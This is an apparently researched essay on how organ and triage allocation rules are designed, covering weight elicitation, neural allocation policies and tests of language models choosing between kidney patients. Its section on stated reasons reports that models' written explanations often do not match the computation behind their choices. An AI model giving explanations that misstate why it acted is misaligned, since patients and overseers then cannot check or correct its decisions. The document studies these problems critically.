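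This is a good argument against pairwise comparisons for people whose priorities are about results, but not all priorities are. Past living donors get points in the US lung score out of gratitude or fairness, and a patient who has waited longest may feel owed the next organ regardless of the effect on national totals. Bunnik describes the medical ethicist Robert Veatch's view that principles of justice rank above good consequences, so that equal treatment limits what may be done to increase benefit. Someone who agrees with Veatch can't express that by choosing between two sets of totals, so asking only about results favors one side of an ethical dispute without telling respondents that the dispute exists.

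### Working backwards to the lung score

The US lung score came partly from this approach, in a version that kept the weights public. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues explain in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that committees used to propose a rule, wait for a simulation, and try again. They simulated more than 30 options this way for the kidney revision. Debating the weights directly was no easier, since it meant "mixing apples & oranges" with little idea of what results the weights would produce.

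The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the lung score and simulated each set 20 times on records from 2009 to 2011. They recorded 47 outcomes, including deaths on the waiting list and gaps in transplant rates between blood types. They then fitted simple formulas that predict each outcome from the weights. On weights held back for testing, the formulas explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variation. With these formulas, a computer could find in seconds the weights predicted to give the fewest deaths on the list while keeping the median trip under a chosen distance and not widening the blood type gaps.

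Repeating the search with different distance limits showed that deaths fell as lungs travelled further, but that longer trips saved few additional lives once the weight on placement efficiency dropped to about 10 percent. The committee chose 10 percent. A similar analysis showed that children needed a weight of at least 15 to 20 percent to keep their high level of access, and the committee chose 20. The committee's survey had given similar figures.

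The curve shows how many deaths a longer trip prevents, but the committee still had to decide how many extra miles were worth accepting to prevent one more. Stopping at the bend was therefore a value judgement, and someone who would accept any distance to prevent another death would have gone past it. The curve let the committee make that judgement with more information than it would have had from the weights alone. *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) presents the method as a general way to combine ethical theory, data and the views of the people affected, and *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) applies it to kidneys.

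The forecasts were less reliable than the method, and a limit on simulated inequality protects patients only if the simulation is accurate. The researchers' simulations predicted 62 fewer deaths on the lung waiting list each year, while the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients predicted 87. MIT Sloan quoted one of the researchers as saying that the new system was projected to be more equitable across blood groups, but the OPTN had to correct the blood type points six months after launch.

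### Forty questions about hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues go further by using people's answers to learn the trade-offs between results and by replacing the readable score with a neural network. Respondents compared two imaginary versions of the US heart allocation system, each described by six nationwide results. They could choose either version or answer "too close to call".

A utility function then scores each version. Like the lung score, it is a weighted sum, with each result rated from 0 at the worst end of its range to 1 at the best. The last column of the table shows the average weights as exchange rates.

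| Result for the whole system | Range | Average weight | Change worth as much as one more life-year per heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | – |
| Survival for one year among listed patients who get no transplant | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 3.9 points |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 15 points |
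| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 13 points |
| Average distance a heart travels | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 544 miles |

"Hard to match" means having type O blood or antibodies against more than half of donors.

The program chooses each question to rule out as many sets of weights as possible. With only two results, life-years and waiting-list survival, the first question might compare version A, which gains 3.4 more life-years per heart, with version B, which gains 10 more points of survival. Each gain is a fifth of that result's range, so someone who picks A must give life-years more than half the weight. The next question tests 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining weights, by comparing 1.7 more life-years in A with 15 more points of survival in B. If the person now picks B, the weight on life-years must lie between 0.5 and 0.75.

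With six results, the program does this for up to 30 questions. If the weights are still too uncertain, it starts a second phase with millions of candidate sets of weights. The respondent's choices rank a small sample of these candidates, and the program removes every other candidate that the ranking rules out. The second phase guarantees an answer within a set margin of error if people answer consistently. In computer tests, the two phases together needed fewer questions than either alone.

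Twenty-six people finished, answering an average of 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). Each then answered 10 new questions to test the fitted weights, which predicted 75.8 percent of the answers exactly, or 80 percent after leaving out the "too close to call" answers. Some misses were near ties. When Zilberstein and colleagues counted a prediction as correct unless it favoured the wrong version by more than 0.1 on the utility scale, agreement rose to 91.2 percent.

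The remaining errors could mean that people wavered or that a weighted sum misdescribes what they want. Repeating some questions would help show which. The researchers chose a weighted sum partly for practical reasons. They prove that if they assumed only that improving a result never makes a policy less desirable, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of results. But many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidneys used thresholds, and someone might also want no group's transplant rate to fall below 50 percent, which no set of fixed weights can express.

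To look for such patterns, the researchers used language models to predict the check answers of the 13 people who had explained at least one choice in writing. The researchers gave the models each person's earlier answers and explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6 to 73.1% |
| Language model that also saw the weighted sum's prediction | 72.3 to 79.2% |
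| Weighted sum for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6 to 77.7% |

The ranges cover three language models. All of them did worse than the weighted sum, even when they could have copied its prediction, so departing from it lowered their accuracy. This is a reason to prefer the simpler method here, but only weak evidence that people's values are weighted sums. The gap was small, with the best language model getting 103 of the 130 answers right and the weighted sum 107. Two of the three models were also small, and a predictor can fail to find a threshold that exists.

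### Learning from hindsight

The researchers averaged the 26 people's weights into one utility function and trained a policy to maximise it:

1. They took the records of donor hearts and waiting patients from January to March 2019.
2. Knowing everything that happened in those months, a program worked out which patient should have received each heart to give the highest utility overall.
3. They trained a neural network to pick the same patients without knowing the future.
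4. They tested the network on simulated allocation from April to December 2019.

For each heart, the policy starts with every patient's predicted gain in life-years. The network then adds to or subtracts from each prediction to account for the other results and for the patient's chances of getting a different heart later. In the blood type example, it should learn to hold type O hearts back from AB patients.

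The researchers compared the network with the current US rule, with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to whoever is predicted to gain the most life-years, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight.

| | Current rule | Greedy | Network | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
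| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

### How much did the elicited values matter?

The network reached 95 percent, compared with 66 percent for the current rule, but the greedy policy reached 92 percent without using anyone's answers. The greedy policy therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the network's improvement over the current rule. By the study's own weights, life-years also account for about nine-tenths of the network's improvement.

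The percentages depend on where each scale starts. The current rule's 4.53 life-years fell below the range's minimum of 5. If the range had run from 0 to 17 instead of 5 to 22, every trade-off would be the same, but the current rule would reach 73 percent of the hindsight utility instead of 66. The share of the gap between the current rule and hindsight that each policy closes is a fairer measure, because moving the start of a scale doesn't affect it. The greedy policy closes 77 percent of the gap and the network closes 84 percent.

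The weights also did not determine which of the two beat the current rule. The network did better than that rule on everything except distance, so it would have scored higher under almost any weights, much as the new bullet did in Denver.

The elicited values accounted for more of the difference between the network and the greedy policy. The network produced 0.11 fewer life-years per heart but raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. Under the national totals shown to respondents, this means roughly 380 fewer life-years a year, with about 54 more transplants in the first group and 83 more in the second, though some patients belong to both. Part of the gain for hard-to-match patients may come from planning ahead for type O patients, which could happen even if life-years were the only goal.

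The study gives little assurance that its respondents would find that trade reasonable, though many people would. The network beats the greedy policy by 0.011 on the utility scale, while the fitted weights mispredicted a fifth of people's clear preferences, some by more than 0.1. Averaging across 26 people cancels some of this error, but not any bias they share. The simplest check is to show respondents the greedy and network columns and ask which they prefer. Developers could also train the network on equal weights, or on one respondent's weights, and count how many hearts would then go to different patients.

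### Who answered, and what they saw

The 26 respondents came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The published breakdown lists nobody as Black and doesn't show whether anyone was a heart patient or a transplant doctor. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but that doesn't make the sample representative of them or anyone else. The sample is large enough to test a method but far too small to set national priorities.

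Another 22 people began but gave up, after about eight questions on average. The researchers excluded their answers, so the weights come from the 54 percent who continued. If people who found the trade-offs distasteful or confusing left early, the average would not reflect their views.

The respondents who stayed also disagreed with each other. The standard deviation for the weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.16, larger than the average weight of 0.10, so a few people probably cared a lot about these patients and most cared very little. Averaging raises the same problems here as it does for weights on patients, and a better sample would not remove them.

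It is also unclear whether people can judge figures for a whole country. The survey showed annual totals next to the percentages to help respondents. In a sample question, version B had 692 fewer deaths a year than version A and 2,447 more life-years, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. These numbers are more informative than words like "urgency" or "equity", but most people have no experience of weighing hundreds of deaths against thousands of life-years, and may go by whichever number looks biggest.

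Some of the imaginary systems were also impossible. Version A in the sample question had 3,857 transplants a year, but its life-year and mileage totals imply only about 3,490 donor hearts. The researchers used imaginary results so that the weights would remain useful if medicine or the supply of hearts changed, which works if people apply the same weights across the whole range of results. In the sample question, only 53.5 percent of patients in version A survived a year without a transplant, compared with about 87 percent in the simulations. People may well care more about an extra percentage point of survival when nearly half the patients are dying.

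### What six averages leave out

Someone has to choose which results respondents see, and this choice can matter more than the weights. The researchers chose the six results with clinical experts, and none of them concerns age. Younger patients often have more years to gain, so a policy that doubles life-years per heart may do so partly by passing over older people. If it did, respondents would have had no way to notice or object. The only result related to waiting time is the share of patients who get a heart within a year.

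Averages also don't show how a result is spread among people. Two hearts that add 10 years each count the same as one that adds 19 and one that adds 1. Because the utility function is a sum, it sets no limit on how badly one group can do if the others gain enough. Under the average weights, one more life-year per heart would make up for a 15-point fall in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities. Some respondents who gave that rate a low weight when the differences were small might reject this trade-off.

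One remedy is to add limits that apply to individual patients. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes maximising the expected benefit from transplants under two restrictions. The rule may act on a predicted difference between patients only if that difference is sufficiently certain, and it may not pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a gain that is small or doubtful. Lin tried this on US liver records as a proof of concept. A program could search for the best policy within such limits, and a patient could understand them without knowing any of the weights. The committee would still have to decide what counts as a high risk and a small gain.

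### Trusting the simulator

All the results in the table come from a simulation, and the network's advantage depends on forecasts of how long each patient would live with and without each heart. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group built its first heart simulator. Given two recipients, the group's model of survival after a transplant correctly picked the one whose heart would last longer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This accuracy matches that of the best published models. The group's model of survival on the waiting list reached 73 percent.

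A policy that picks the patient with the largest forecast gain will also tend to pick patients whose forecasts are too high. If 100 patients would each gain 7 years and their forecasts are typically off by 2 years, the highest forecast will be about 12 years, but the patient chosen will gain only 7. A simulator that scores the policy using the same forecasts will report a gain of 12. Forecasts would avoid this problem if they were right on average for every kind of patient, which even weak forecasts can be. But the models were trained on the donor-patient pairs that the old rule produced, and the new policies choose different pairs. Anagnostides and colleagues warn, for example, that forecasts for long distances may be unreliable because few past hearts travelled far.

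The first simulator also needed an outcome for patients who received a heart in reality but not under the new policy, and Anagnostides and colleagues assumed that these patients would remain stable. The current rule gives hearts to the most urgent patients, so this assumption would keep those patients alive in the simulation even if a new policy passed them over.

This could greatly affect the 2026 preference study. Preventing one death on the waiting list counts as much as about 18 life-years, going by the average weights and the totals shown to respondents. That is nearly twice what a typical heart adds under the network. People with those priorities would seem to want urgent patients to come first, at least when those patients would die if passed over. Yet the trained policy closely resembles one that maximises life-years, because waiting-list survival hardly changes in the simulation,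 rising by only 0.3 points even with perfect hindsight. If the newer simulator still treats passed-over patients as stable, it may leave out the deaths that respondents most wanted to prevent. A developer should rerun the test with those patients declining at realistic rates before concluding which policy people would prefer.

The size of the benefit also varies between simulators. Both the 2025 paper and *Learning Potentials* tested a greedy policy on April to December 2019 with a limit of 1,000 nautical miles, assuming that hospitals accept every heart. The 2025 paper reports an average gain of about 1,950 life-years a month, while *Learning Potentials* reports 3,280. Hospitals actually refuse most offers, and Anagnostides and colleagues estimate that universal acceptance would raise the greedy policy's total by about 23 percent.

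### Is the network worth it?

Most earlier research on training organ allocation policies took the goal as given, usually maximizing life-years. Zilberstein and colleagues describe two examples, OrganITE and its successor, OrganSync. OrganITE, from 2020, ranks matches by the organ's estimated effect on the patient and by how scarce that kind of organ is. OrganSync sorts organs into types and keeps a separate queue of patients for each. *Learning Potentials* also aimed only to maximize life-years, and it compared readable policies with neural networks.

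| Policy | Life-years gained per month |
|---|---|
| Current US rule | 1,422 |
| Points score with optimised weights | 2,354 |
| Greedy | 3,280 |
| Greedy with readable adjustments, such as points for blood type | 3,297 |
| Greedy with a neural network's adjustments | 3,302 |
| Hindsight | 3,475 |

The network gained about 5 more life-years a month than the readable adjustments, a difference of less than 0.2 percent. The points score did much worse than both, and the researchers conclude that such scores are too restrictive. But the score they tested used the OPTN's published considerations for hearts, which did not include predicted life-years. The lung score already counts expected survival with and without a transplant, so a points score for hearts could too.

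The current rule may need less change than the table suggests. Anagnostides and colleagues tested two amendments in their simulator. One barred any transplant forecast to shorten the patient's life, and the other ranked patients within the same category by predicted benefit instead of waiting time. Over three months, the two together achieved 84 percent of the greedy policy's improvement. A committee could add both to the existing policy in a few sentences, and patients could debate them.

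With a network, the public could still debate the weights on the six results, but a patient couldn't learn from those weights why someone else came first. The OPTN also couldn't delete a single faulty term, as it did when it removed race from the kidney donor index. Readable adjustments only partly avoid these problems, because the survival model beneath them uses 120 facts about each donor and patient.

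The network might have a larger advantage when it balances six goals instead of one. A developer who wants to use the network should train a readable version on the same utility function and report how the two differ on all six results. If the difference is as small as it was for life-years, there is little reason to give up a rule that people can check.

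## Using a language model to make the choice

A large language model can choose between two patients without a survey, a set of weights or a stated goal. Someone describes both patients in ordinary words and asks the model who should get the kidney. The model can also use facts that no survey listed. But its priorities come from text and feedback that its developer collected for other purposes, and nobody chose those priorities for allocating organs.

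A language model comes with a full set of priorities, whereas a developer who fits weights starts with none and adds those that people's judgements support. A developer who uses a language model has to discover its priorities by testing and then try to change them. One way to change them is to write instructions or sample decisions into the prompt, the text that the model responds to. Another is fine-tuning, or training the model further on decisions people have made.

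### Priorities nobody specified

Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models questions about kidney patients that people had answered in three earlier studies, to find out which priorities the models start with.

| Source of the questions | What the patients differed in | Human answers | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indecision Modeling* | Age, drinking, number of dependants | 14 pairs | 60 rounds of all 14 pairs |
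| Freedman and colleagues | Age, drinking, skin cancer | 28 pairs, 289 people | 30 rounds of all 28 pairs |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Features such as years gained, waiting time and criminal record | Clear and controversial pairs, 150 people | 30 answers to each pair |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer models their makers have since released could have quite different priorities. The researchers told the models that whoever missed out would probably die within a year, which makes the choice starker than most real kidney offers. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) contrasts the models with human doctors, but the people in the comparison were survey respondents.

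When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They also matched the majority in the clear cases from Boerstler and colleagues, where typically more than 90 percent of people gave the same answer.

Most people favoured the patient with more dependants, but in the three pairs that differed only in this, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer in 65 to 92 percent of its answers. Dickerson and colleagues call the model completely misaligned with people on this point. The order of the patients may partly explain the result, because the patient with fewer dependants came first in all three pairs. When the researchers swapped the order, the model's preferred patient changed in 5 of the 14 pairs, and in all 5 the patients had different numbers of dependants.

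The models also combined considerations differently. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by each of the eight patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey.

| Patient | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 77 | 83 | 81 | 85 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63 | 60 | 72 | 43 |
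| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56 | 58 | 47 | 68 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 44 | 42 | 53 | 34 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36 | 41 | 31 | 51 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 24 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro put the patients in the same order as people did. Llama 3.3 put all four light drinkers ahead of all four heavy drinkers, and DeepSeek-R1 put all four 30-year-olds ahead of all four 70-year-olds. People usually favoured the young too, but they ranked a healthy, light-drinking 70-year-old above a 30-year-old who was unhealthy and drank heavily. DeepSeek-R1's ranking is more like a set of ranked age categories.

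Dickerson and colleagues say these single-feature preferences hold regardless of everything else, but the win rates imply some exceptions. If age always decided, every 30-year-old would beat all four 70-year-olds and so win at least 57 percent of seven comparisons, but the least favoured 30-year-old won 53 percent.

In several of the controversial pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people passed over. The models gave more weight than people did to years gained and to hours of work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. In the models' choices, other considerations, such as having children to support, seldom outweighed a patient's criminal record. Going against a majority of 53 percent, as in one of these pairs, is not much of an error, but a single model would resolve nearly every such case the same way, for reasons nobody had approved.

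### Small changes to the prompt

In most of the tests, the researchers left the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from favouring light drinkers over younger patients to putting the younger patient first regardless of drinking. When a young heavy drinker competed with an older light drinker in the same health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever appeared as Patient A.

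So a committee could test GPT-4o in one long conversation, approve its priorities, and then get the opposite priorities when the hospital started a new conversation for each kidney. But in the 14 pairs that varied age, drinking and dependants, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the same patient whether the researchers removed the history, shuffled the questions or swapped the patients.

Some of the reported instability may come from the tests. The researchers varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Six of the nine models reversed their choice on the same two questions at temperatures 0 and 2, but not at the default of 1. Randomness is unlikely to reverse choices at both extremes but not in the middle, so the questions may have differed between runs.

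### Models that rarely decline to choose

Across the 14 pairs, 17.3 percent of people's answers differed from the most common human answer. The models' answers differed from their own most common answer between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of the time. These figures measure how varied the answers were, not how often a model disagreed with people, so a model that always chose the patient most people rejected would score zero.

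Part of the gap arises because the study compares many people with one model. Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals also mostly give the same answer when a case is repeated, even if the case divides the group. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model for all its cases, so the fair comparison is between that model and the whole population. That is a good reason to worry about giving one model so much power, but it doesn't show that the model is more rigid than any one surgeon.

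A more informative test offered a coin flip as a third option. People used it across most of the pairs, and the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most, but still far less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped a coin almost every time, but they were also producing gibberish.

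A doctor who consulted one of these models would get an equally firm answer whether people were evenly divided on the case or nearly all agreed. Nothing in the answer would prompt the doctor to stop and think, although prompting such reflection was the main benefit Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hoped for when they proposed a model to advise the surgeon at 3 a.m.

### Training on human choices

The easiest way to change a model's priorities is to show it examples. Dickerson and colleagues had 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They put 20 of one person's decisions into the prompt and asked the model to predict the other 20. With the examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58.5 to 64.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4 percent, so the examples contained plenty of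 information that the language models did not use.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested the models on each person's remaining ten. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the computation needed. The table shows the percentage of human decisions each model predicted correctly.

| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
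|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

The training moved the models' priorities toward people's. The models chose lighter drinkers more often than before and patients with fewer dependants less often.

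But the best of them only matched the decision tree, which needs at most four yes-or-no questions to reach an answer. A committee could print that tree on one page and argue about each branch. When three numbers describe each patient, there is little reason to use a model with 14 billion parameters instead. A language model might be worth using to read doctors' notes or unusual case histories, but this experiment didn't test that.

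More training might not raise accuracy much either. The fine-tuned models were given information about the patients but not about who was judging them, so when two people disagreed about the same patients, the models could not match both. The small network was more accurate with 20 decisions from one person (82.4 percent) than with 3,960 from everybody (76.6 percent), though the test questions differed slightly. Many of the remaining errors may therefore reflect disagreement between people, which no single set of priorities can remove.

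None of the four models flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model that flipped a coin on a random quarter of cases would miss about 75 percent of the person's coin flips by chance. The models learned that people sometimes decline to choose, but did not reliably learn when. A hospital that sent a human reviewer only the cases where the model flipped a coin would miss most of the cases where people hesitate.

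Dickerson and colleagues suggest training the model on the full range of human answers to each case instead of on single decisions. The model might then at least learn which cases people disagree about.

### Matching one medic at a time

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has taken a different approach to disagreement, in which it tries to match a system to one trusted decision-maker. Its In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. The programme took this approach because, as its manager Matt Turek explained in DARPA's launch announcement (2022), the usual tests of AI need cases where people agree on the right answer, and triage has too few of them. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as algorithms that people trust to make such decisions independently.

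The first task is to measure the medic's attributes. The later experiments used four: how much the medic favours patients who were not to blame for the situation ("merit focus"), favours members of their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of treating those already found. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team measures such attributes. The team asks about a series of hard choices and records the answers as a probability distribution, which shows both a medic's usual answer and how much their answers vary. It then calculates how far the AI's distribution differs from the medic's.

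Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. They asked fewer and smoothed the results statistically, but smoothing can't supply information about choices they didn't ask about. They also assume that an attribute stays fixed when behaviour changes. A medic who first treats the patients most likely to survive and later treats the most critical may be applying the same priority in new circumstances, but researchers using a short questionnaire would struggle to distinguish this from a change of mind.

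The second task is to steer the model. Early versions did this through the prompt. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. When prompted to put a strong emphasis on what people deserve, it chose the other person and cited "moral merit".

The contractor Kitware later gave the final choice to a simple formula instead of the language model. As Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains, the model now rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the formula selects the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose the model rates treating the thief at 0.1 for merit focus and treating the other person at 0.9. For a medic who scores 0.8 on merit focus, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the formula puts the other person first. For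 a medic who scores 0.2, they are 0.1 and 0.7, so it puts the thief first.

In this simple form, the method makes the same choice whether the thief has a broken arm or is bleeding to death, unless his injuries change the ratings or severity is one of the attributes. A medic who scores 0.5 produces a tie. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which sets out the method, excludes ties from its accuracy figures, although a person might well hesitate in these cases.

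### Does matching earn trust?

The programme's evaluation team tested the matched systems on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that participants saw decisions from a system matched to them, one deliberately mismatched and one unadjusted, then rated their trust in each. Trust rose with the similarity between participant and system, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the systems varied on one attribute and 0.23 when they varied on several, so similarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

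When participants had to choose between the matched and unadjusted systems, they picked the matched one 85 percent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because people can consistently prefer one of two systems without trusting either very much. It also doesn't show that medics would rather delegate than decide for themselves, since deciding for themselves was not an option. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 percent. Kitware's other account describes the goal as a preference for matched systems over unadjusted ones. The experiment tested this second, much smaller claim.

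British researchers ran trials with the same tools in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, reports that participants decided whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about machines, but doesn't show whether they would have delegated to a medic they knew was an AI. Dstl's announcement in March 2026 gave no results.

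Sara Gerke, a law professor who studies AI in health care, raised several objections when the programme began. She told Proto (2022) that decisions about transplants or triage, where one person may die so that another can live, need a model whose logic people can follow. She also warned that people are especially likely to follow a machine's advice in emergencies, and asked whether medics would have to obey the system when they disagreed with it.

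A medic may also trust a system because it shares a bad priority, such as favouring the medic's own unit, so a higher trust score is not evidence that the system's priorities are good. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took somewhat more or less personal risk than they would. However, medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put their own group first. An institution would need to fix some priorities for everyone and let only the others vary.

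A system with matching values may still be bad at triage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate also depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are and what actions it can take. Trusting a system with every possible problem would require a near-perfect match in values and complete trust in its beliefs.

DARPA (2023) planned to move from small units to mass-casualty events in the second phase, but Kitware now describes its work in that phase, which began in April 2025, as cybersecurity. The method would be harder to apply to organ allocation, because a medic who delegates triage hands over their own decision, while a national waiting list ranks many doctors' patients at once.

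### Spread, majority or reasons

Suppose 70 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A and 30 percent to patient B. A model that reproduced this split would choose A in 70 percent of identical cases. It would agree with a randomly chosen person 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always chose A would agree 70 percent of the time. Developers who judge a model by its accuracy will therefore push it towards the majority answer, even if they set out to represent disagreement.

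The spread of answers correctly describes what people think, but using it to decide amounts to picking one respondent at random for each case. Dickerson and colleagues sensibly recommend showing users several plausible answers with the frequency of each, and recording every case in which the system declines to choose. This lets a person see the disagreement instead of leaving chance to settle it.

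Following the majority treats identical patients alike, but it gives a 53 percent majority the same force as a 99 percent one.

Keswani and colleagues favour a third aim, that a system standing in for a person should reason as that person would with enough time and information. They asked 150 Americans which kind of AI they would prefer in each of 16 areas if all kinds were equally accurate. In five areas, including medical allocation, most chose an AI with human reasoning. In more detailed questions about kidneys and self-driving cars, over a quarter rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with sufficient time and information.

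The survey's wording probably favoured the human-reasoning AI, which it described as working like "a thoughtful, informed person", while the alternative used reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign". Some critics also hold that trust should depend on how well a system performs, not on how it reaches its answers. That argument is persuasive for survival forecasts, but less so for choosing between urgency and benefit, where performance can only be measured by agreement with people who disagree with each other.

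For organ allocation, a reasoned answer seems the best of the three, because a patient can challenge a reason and a committee can apply it to a case that no survey covered. But the institution must accept the reasons, and they must be the ones that actually produced the ranking.

### Can the stated reasons be trusted?

Language models readily explain their choices, but a fluent explanation can have little to do with what caused the choice. Keswani and colleagues cite research finding that models' written reasoning often doesn't match the computation behind the output. They add that training a model on written principles doesn't solve this, because the model can cite a principle that had no influence on its choice.

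*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), a triage study, sampled several answers to the same question and combined them into one. It then displayed the reasoning from a randomly selected sample that had given the winning answer. A medic would see one of several arguments for the choice, and the others might have relied on different reasons.

The kidney tests show how misleading an explanation could be. If swapping the order of two patients changes who gets the kidney, the order affected the choice, and any explanation based only on age or dependants is incomplete.

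Experiments are better evidence of why a model made a choice than the model's own explanation. If a model attributes its choice to a patient's two children, a tester can remove the children from the description and see whether the choice changes. The thief example passes this kind of test, because the researchers changed only the emphasis on what people deserve and the choice changed. Such tests can show that a fact mattered in the cases tried, but not that it will matter in the same way for the next patient.

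With Kitware's design, anyone who has the ratings and the medic's profile can recalculate the choice. But a language model still produces the ratings, and its written reasons for them may be no more reliable than reasons for a choice. A developer could go further by using the language model only to extract facts from medical notes, such as years on dialysis, and using a published rule to rank the patients. Staff could check those facts against the patient's record, which they can't do with a rating for moral merit.

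## Deciding whether a learned allocator may be used

A committee deciding whether to approve a learned allocator should compare it with the rule it would replace, because explicit rules have faults too. *Beyond generic principles*, an ethical framework for AI in transplantation, reports that reviews consistently find machine learning predicts survival more accurately than the standard scores, which counts in the allocator's favour. But the paper also describes the work of turning such models into ethically governed allocation systems as far from complete, and more accurate predictions don't answer the questions in this table.

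| Question | Explicit rule | Learned allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Can patients find out why they ranked where they did? | Yes, if someone helps them work through the formula | Only if people can read the model, or through an explanation produced afterwards |
| What happens in a case nobody foresaw? | Doctors can take it to a review panel | The model ranks the patient anyway, unless its builders prevent that |
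| Can a forbidden consideration return through other data? | Yes, usually through a term that people can find and delete | Yes, possibly through a combination of inputs that nobody has listed |
| Who approves a change? | A board, usually after public comment | Possibly nobody, if the developer treats retraining as maintenance |
| How will hospitals respond? | They learn the criteria and may treat patients to fit them | They may do the same, but it is harder to predict which inputs they will target |

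The committee should choose its tests, and decide which results would stop approval, before it sees any results, because a developer can otherwise explain away almost any failure.

### Reasons a patient can check

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that serious decisions call for models people can follow directly. Keswani and colleagues use her distinction between an interpretable model, whose workings people can understand and evaluate, and an explained one, for which a separate method produces reasons after the fact. Rudin objects that if an explanation always agreed with the model, it could replace the model, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matches the model for 90 percent of patients, a patient who asks why she came 40th can't tell whether she is one of the other 10 percent.

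Rudin also argues that interpretable models are not usually less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as waiting-list records mostly do. The organ studies so far support her, since interpretable models roughly matched a neural network in the heart simulations and the best language model in the kidney tests.

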